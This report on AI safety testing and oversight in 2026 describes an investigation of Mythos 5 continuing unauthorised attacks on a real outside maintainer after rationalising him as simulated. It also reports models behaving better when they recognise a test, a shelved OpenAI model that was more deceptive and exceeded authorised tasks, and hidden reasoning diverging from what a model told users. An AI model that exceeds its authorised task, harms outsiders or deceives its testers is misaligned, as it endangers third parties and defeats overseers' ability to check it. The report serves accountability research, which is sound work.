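During the test, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines whether this belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model works from a written summary of what it has already done. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise, and let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

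After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. But it continued the attack in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 runs.

Mythos 5's arguments for treating the maintainer as simulated were often bad. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues looked for 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all the invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, which allowed the model to carry on. They call this motivated reasoning and think its most likely source is training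 that rewards a model for completing tasks. That explanation is tentative because they had no access to Anthropic's training data.

UK AISI and Anthropic shared findings during the investigation and published separate reports on 23 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) found that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) reported that the company judged the behaviour severe. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) argued that test environments must prevent harm even when a model misbehaves.

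The researchers also wanted to know whether other models would do the same. They wrote 100 simulated hacking challenges, in each of which a model had already failed several times and could try to attack an outsider instead:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning for not doing so |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
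| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low figure does not always mean restraint, since GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack mainly because it ran into practical difficulties that a more capable model might overcome.

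### Why the newer Claude models may have behaved better

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 within two months of the incident, and both did far better than Mythos 5. But they were also much more likely to recognise that somebody was testing their behaviour, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2 per cent of its runs. Their better results therefore do not establish that Anthropic corrected a fault UK AISI had exposed.

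An invented example shows how much this could matter. An old model attacks in 60 out of 100 runs and never suspects a test. Its successor suspects a test in 90 out of 100 runs and attacks in none of them, but it attacks in six of the other ten. The overall attack rate has fallen tenfold, from 60 per cent to 6 per cent, but the rate in runs where the model suspects nothing is still 60 per cent. The successor has learned to recognise tests, and may be no safer when it is working for a customer.

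Järviniemi and colleagues therefore did not attribute the improvement to better alignment, although they did not rule it out. UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Signs that awareness of being tested had shaped a model's choice appeared in 43 per cent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32 per cent for Opus 5, according to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026).

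Even if the newer models are safer, UK AISI may not be the reason. Mythos 5.1 was ready by 9 September, six weeks after the incident, and Opus 5.5 went on sale on 22 September. The investigation was published a month later, too late to influence either model, though the earlier incident report and private discussions might have done so. Anthropic's own break-ins had also given it a reason to change its training. OpenAI's models got worse on the same test, from 0 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. The last figure is hard to interpret, because 89 per cent of GPT-6 Astra's runs included a statement that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

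The size of the improvement also depends on the test. eWeek reports that in Anthropic's own simulations, Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. UK AISI also found that the newer model did better, but the rate it measured for Mythos 5.1 was about a hundredth of Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's two pauses and the model it shelved

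The export-control order of June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, but the other major interruptions that year were the developers' own decisions. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026). OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

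OpenAI also dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Reuters report of 28 September, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

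These decisions show that competitive pressure does not always prevail. OpenAI held back a finished model in the same autumn that Anthropic launched Opus 5.5, and no testing body had ordered it to. But OpenAI gave up less than the word "shelved" suggests, because the model's replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (2026). Customers waited only about a month longer for an upgrade. OpenAI's second pause also stopped training but not sales, and the company launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days into it.

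OpenAI also had commercial reasons to act, because companies do not want to buy an AI agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. Similarly, the chemical companies in Responsible Care seem to have reduced accidents at their own plants but not the pollution that harmed their neighbours. A model that serves its customers well but endangers other people would be a harder test of a developer's restraint. Anthropic's decision to offer its first Mythos model only to selected customers comes closer to such a test, because the danger was that buyers would use the model's hacking skills against others.

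Politics may have mattered too. The government had restricted new models from both OpenAI and Anthropic in June, and OpenAI signed the White House accord the day after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra. A scandal over a deceptive model would have been particularly damaging that week. Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much politics mattered compared with the test results.

An outside test may also have contributed. On 28 September, the day Reuters reported the decision, the AI Security Institute published its finding that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. That resembles the problem reported in GPT-6.1 Astra. If the institute told OpenAI before publishing, the finding could have led the company to examine the next model more closely. But OpenAI attributed its decision to its own tests, and the shared date is weak evidence otherwise.

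All of these interruptions lasted weeks. Anthropic's delay to its next training run, announced in November, was also initially set at six weeks. The evidence fits a modest version of the claim about competition, in which rivals limit how long a developer will stop but do not prevent it from stopping.

### Why the public evidence is hard to interpret

Developers decide which models to submit, and when. UK AISI could not influence the release of Mythos 5.1, for example, because it did not receive the model in time. A developer could also submit only the models it is most confident about. Testers would then find few serious problems, and their work would look less useful than it would have been on the other models.

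Published findings may not be typical. Brundage and colleagues point out that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether somebody softened or withheld a negative result. A developer and a testing body both benefit from announcing that the developer fixed a flaw in a day, but neither gains much by announcing that it ignored a warning. OpenAI did not say how many of its dozen or so reports remained unresolved, so it is unclear whether the company resolved nearly all of them or left the most difficult ones alone.

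Publishing a finding solves this problem only if the developer's response is public too. Earlier in 2026, the AI Security Institute tested whether models would continue sabotage already under way. When Anthropic's Mythos Preview did so, its private reasoning differed from what it told the user in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 to 8 per cent for two older Claude models. That looks like an early sign of the dishonesty that Mythos 5 showed in July. To know whether the finding had any effect, an outsider would need to see what Anthropic did about it before releasing Mythos 5. Most of the institute's publications about named models describe what the models can do or how they behave, but not how the developer responded.

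Research on AI testing has no good comparison group, unlike the studies of Responsible Care. Only a few companies train frontier models, and those that accept government testing differ from the others in size, staff and attitude to risk.

When British access was interrupted in September 2026, developers released several models that UK AISI had not tested first. Researchers could compare the number of serious flaws that people found in those models after release with the number in models the institute had tested. But there are very few models to compare, American agencies were still testing some of them, and more capable models attract more attackers. The comparison could therefore show a very large effect of testing but would probably miss a moderate one.

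### A record of findings and responses

A shared record could answer the questions that MPs asked in 2024 about the British institute's tests. The entry for Halden 4 might look like this:

| What the record contains | Halden 4 | What it would help to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Version and date received | Final model, with and without the filter, on 3 March | Whether testers had the right model in time |
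| Planned release date, entered before testing | 24 March | Whether a finding caused a delay |
| Flaws the company already knew about, sealed before testing | 20 | What the company would have found anyway |
| Testers' findings, entered before the company replies | 12 flaws, one of them severe | Whether anyone softened the result later |
| Response and retest | Filter repaired on 29 March, and testers failed to break it on 30 March | Whether the repair worked |
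| Decision and reason | Released on 31 March, a week late, to repair the filter | Whether the finding affected the release |

The sealed list is the most valuable part. If eight of the testers' 12 flaws are also on Halden's list of 20, the testers found four that the company had missed. The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist in total, by a method that ecologists use to count animals:

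total flaws = company's flaws × testers' flaws ÷ flaws found by both = 20 × 12 ÷ 8 = 30

Together they found 24, which leaves about six undiscovered. The method assumes the two searches were independent and every flaw was equally easy to find. But both teams will tend to miss the same difficult flaws, so the true number is probably higher. The share of flaws that only outsiders find could also change over time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that OpenAI already uses AI models to search its own systems for ways an attacker could get in.

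A lottery could supply the missing comparison group. Government testers do not have time to examine every product in depth, so they could choose at random which of the less dangerous ones to test before release and which to test afterwards. If the products tested first had fewer serious flaws in their first months on sale, early testing would be the likely reason, because chance alone had decided the order. It would be irresponsible to do this with a model that might help someone build a weapon.

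Testers could publish the number of flaws, their severity, the dates and the company's decisions after a delay of some months. The public would not need to see how any attack worked. Brundage and colleagues suggest a similar division for audits, in which boards and sometimes regulators would get full reports and everyone else would get edited versions. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommends a system for reporting harm that AI causes after release, and legal protection for outside evaluators. Linking these harm reports to the test record would allow the kind of check that Kahane made with fatal car crashes.

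With a few years of entries, researchers could also measure the effect of competition by comparing how developers responded to equally severe findings when a rival was about to launch and when none was. If competition weakens the influence of testing, developers should delay releases less often when a rival is about to launch. But the record would have to be complete, because a developer free to leave out entries would be most tempted to do so after ignoring a serious warning.

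## Disclosure laws and evaluators placed inside companies

A developer that keeps its own record of test findings can leave out whatever embarrasses it. California, New York and the European Union therefore require every developer above a certain size to make disclosures, though mostly in documents that the developer writes itself. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI also began to let outside evaluators work in their offices. These evaluators can examine the evidence behind the documents, but only with the company's consent.

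### Three sets of rules

California's Senate Bill 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that use more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The companies must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

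New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law. New York kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and set higher fines for repeat violations. It also created an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

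The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act, which is binding. A company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the act in some other way. The code's safety chapter applies to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure, has such risk. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the safety chapter.

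| | California | New York | EU code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sees the framework | The public | The public | The EU's AI Office; the public may get only a summary |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who enforces the rules | Attorney general | Attorney general | European Commission, through the AI Office |
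| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A developer with annual revenue of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million in Europe. California's $1 million fine is less than half an hour of that company's revenue, so the fine alone would hardly deter a company that stood to gain from launching before a rival. A public lawsuit by the attorney general might deter it more.

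None of these rules has much of an enforcement record. New York's have not started, and the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the Californian law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with high cyber ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant the requirement to apply only to models that could also act on their own for long periods. The law requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so it is harder to enforce when a framework is loosely worded.

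### A weaker threshold under each law

Suppose the developer Halden has a biology threshold that compares its models with the tools of 2021. On 1 March it starts comparing them instead with rival models already on sale. Its next model would have crossed the old threshold but does not cross the new one, and Halden releases it on 10 March.

In California, Halden must publish the new framework, with a justification, within 30 days of a "material modification". Zhu points out that the law does not define the term, but a change that lets a company release a model it would otherwise have held back must surely count. The deadline is 31 March, so on a plain reading of the law the model could be on sale for three weeks before the public saw the new threshold, although the risk summary published with the model might reveal the change. Halden's justification could be that the threshold "now reflects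 real-world marginal risk", which is vague but not false. The attorney general could act if Halden released the model while the old text still applied, or lied about following its framework, but not because the new threshold was too weak.

New York's rule on changes is much the same. The new office could criticise Halden's decision, but it could not restore the old threshold.

Under the EU code, Halden must send the AI Office the new text within five business days of adopting it, with a note on how and why it changed. The code allows a signatory to move a threshold, but requires it to keep its framework up to the state of the art and to go ahead with a model only if it judges the systemic risks acceptable. An official could argue that the new threshold fails both requirements. The AI Act also allows the Commission to demand that a company reduce a serious risk, and to restrict or withdraw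 a model from the European market. So only the European rules give a regulator a way to challenge the threshold itself. Nobody yet knows whether the Commission would use that power against a leading American developer.

Readers need both the old and new texts to check Halden's account. Unannounced changes have remained common since the Californian law took effect, and some companies make old versions hard to find. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer had changed a framework's text but kept the same web address or version number. Anthropic publishes a list of changes for four versions of its separate compliance framework, but it has withdrawn the first three texts, so outsiders cannot check the list against them. Regulators could solve this problem cheaply by keeping a public archive.

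A 2026 Illinois law, Senate Bill 315, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with it, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). The EU code also requires signatories to have qualified outsiders test their models. But an auditor who compared Halden's conduct with its published framework would find that Halden had followed its new threshold exactly.

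### The case for working inside a developer

Before AI companies began embedding evaluators, most outside evaluators worked remotely and often saw a model only when it was nearly ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests that late could not have caught the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models may also behave better when they recognise a test, but an evaluator inside the company can read records of what the models did during ordinary work.

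Charnock and colleagues add that some risks depend as much on the company as on the model. A developer may have an excellent program for spotting dangerous behaviour by its AI agents but run it on only half of them, or leave its alerts unread. A remote tester could not discover either problem. Working on site can also be more secure, because the evaluator uses the company's machines and sensitive files never leave the building.

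The first two attempts were small. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another evaluator, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. They could not question the model involved or look directly at data from OpenAI's infrastructure. They had so much material to review that they had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

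Developers have reasons to hesitate. An evaluator who works among their researchers will come across trade secrets by accident and could later join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take away, and requiring a wait before they join a rival. A developer may also fear what the evaluators will find. That fear is harder to accommodate without defeating the purpose of the evaluation, so Charnock and colleagues would let companies redact sensitive information but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

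### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

The terms for outside evaluators used to favour the companies heavily. In November 2025, outside assessors needed OpenAI's written approval to publish, and their contracts treated whatever they learned from an unreleased model as confidential, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Anthropic could likewise have vetoed METR's entire review of part of its August 2026 Risk Report, as Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions, but they had worked only from the company's own internal report.

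On 15 October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced a much closer arrangement, in which six METR employees received nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk-assessment team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they also got company equipment and desks. Anthropic gave up its veto over what METR publishes (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can still require redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

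OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. OpenAI can redact confidential information in their reports and ask them to delay publication. Each of them has a different job:

| Assessor and host | What it examines | Particular limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models and practices, starting with the automation of AI research | Anthropic can redact non-public information |
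| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to get round human control, over four months with six staff | It needs OpenAI's confirmation, or its own evidence, to publish what employees say |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and later its monitoring | The first phase covers that one training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks from early December | It cannot publish results on models that only OpenAI uses |
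| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside a model during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees who were not on the approved list. These are reasonable points about a pilot, but the assessors still received less access than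 Altman had promised.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's terms, under which Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule protects OpenAI from mistaken gossip. But suppose an OpenAI engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. If OpenAI refuses to confirm this and Apollo cannot establish it independently, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but readers would not learn what the engineer had said.

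Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. Transluce has a similar right and will report which access requests OpenAI granted and refused. It will also give an uncensored version of its findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A developer that blocks an awkward question can therefore expect the public to hear about it. This is a clear improvement on 2025, when OpenAI had to approve publication.

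No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep hosting evaluators, though their contracts might. Transluce's published terms do not specify who may end the pilot early, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access that Transluce requests. The two have agreed that they intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

### What METR could tell the public

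The arrangement at Anthropic soon produced a result. In August, Anthropic's public Risk Report had estimated that AI boosted the company's research by less than a factor of two, which mattered because Anthropic's threshold for automated research refers to a doubling in the speed of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a less certain estimate. The central figure was just below two and more likely too high than too low, but according to the private report the true figure could plausibly be above two. Using figures from that report, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, or nearly 24 months of progress in 12.

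On 5 November METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its central estimate, but it gave readers the impression of a wider safety margin than the company's researchers believed they had. An evaluator who saw only the public report could not have discovered this.

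METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, since publishing a method for speeding up AI research would be unlikely to make the race safer, but the redactions leave outsiders to take METR's judgment largely on trust. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have read it differently.

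The assessment changed what the public knew, and NPR reports that it led to calls for new regulation. Its effect on Anthropic's actions is less clear. The company announced a delay to its next training run later in November, but Amodei had been publicly worried about the speed of progress since September, so he may well have ordered the delay anyway.

### Dependence on the host

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose all their financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and the industry. They also want standard contracts, so that a developer cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. They propose an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the American board that oversees the accountants of listed companies.

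Money is the most obvious source of dependence. Anthropic accepts that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially. In September, though, it agreed to pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Accenture also makes money helping businesses adopt AI, so it has little incentive to alarm them. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself thought funding from government or a common pool would be better. With either, no single developer could punish a critical evaluator by cutting off its income.

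Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment. Goodfire is less independent. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like an ordinary contract, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined, which suggests that it values its independence, but it is still an awkward choice of inspector because OpenAI might one day buy it.

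An evaluator that takes no money from developers still needs access. METR's influence comes largely from seeing what others cannot, and a developer that disliked its findings could invite someone else next time. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and the two organisations are too close socially. METR has itself disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them, connections that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

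Gyges wrote this in September, before METR published its disagreement with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold. The disagreement is some evidence that METR will contradict its host, but it was mild, because METR accepted that the overall risk was low. A finding that threatened a major launch would be a much better test of METR's independence.

Brundage and colleagues also propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how far to rely on an audit. At the first level, evaluators still rely heavily on what the company tells them. This was the best that AI evaluators had achieved by January 2026. The second requires auditors to see more private information and look at the whole organisation. At the fourth, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important, but nobody yet knows how to do this for a frontier developer. METR's work at Anthropic is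 probably close to the second level. The narrower pilots at OpenAI look more like a deeper version of the first.

### Resident bank examiners

When Amodei proposed embedded assessors, he compared them to the supervisors who work inside large banks. The comparison is good on access but poor on power:

| | Examiner in a large American bank | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Federal law | Anthropic's consent |
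| Questions to staff | Can examine officers under oath | Cannot compel an answer |
| After finding a serious danger | The regulator can order the bank to stop, fine it or remove its managers | METR can warn Anthropic and, subject to redactions, the public |
| Reports | Normally confidential | Public, with redactions |

The federal agency that supervises national banks is also funded by fees from them, but the fees are compulsory, so a bank cannot withhold them because it dislikes a report. Payment by the inspected company is therefore less dangerous when that company can't refuse the inspection. Boeing employed its delegated inspectors, but they exercised the regulator's authority, whereas METR's staff are not employed by the companies they evaluate and have no regulatory authority.

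METR more closely resembles INPO's nuclear inspectors, but INPO's judgment had influence at Peach Bottom only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had shut the plant, and METR has no such regulator to back it. METR can, however, publish its warnings, an advantage INPO lacked.

A supervisor with legal powers may not use them. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 supervisory findings still open. The Federal Reserve's review found that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. An AI regulator with embedded staff could fail in the same way, particularly if developers paid better than the regulator and knew far more about the technology.

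Charnock and colleagues recommend a middle course for now. Evaluators would work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. A developer would have to give reasons for refusing them access to anything, and would publish its plans for acting on their recommendations. Serious unresolved problems would go to the board and, as the system matured, to a government body. Involving a government body would make the comparison with banks much closer, but only if that body could act on the problems reported to it.

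### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026, the day after Anthropic announced METR's new access, Politico published a confidential bill on the government's powers that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The dispute concerned three provisions of Anthropic's bill.

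Evaluators would not have needed a licence. This has some merit, because few people are qualified to do the work, and a government could use licensing to keep out evaluators it found inconvenient. But without licensing, a developer could more easily choose an undemanding evaluator, which Brundage and colleagues wanted accreditation and standard contracts to prevent.

The government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A court hearing would have protected Anthropic from orders like June's export-control directive. But the standard of proof is the problem, because a government lawyer relying on biology tests as ambiguous as Anthropic's would struggle to show that a catastrophe was imminent and not just possible. Even UK AISI's alarming findings about Mythos 5's attacks on outsiders might not have been enough.

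The bill would also have overridden some state laws. A single national standard is easier for companies to follow than several slightly different ones, but replacing state laws with weaker federal rules could remove developers' existing duties. Anthropic replied that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Six weeks later Amodei called for a federal minimum that states could exceed. Such a minimum would leave the stricter parts of the laws in California, New York and Illinois in place.
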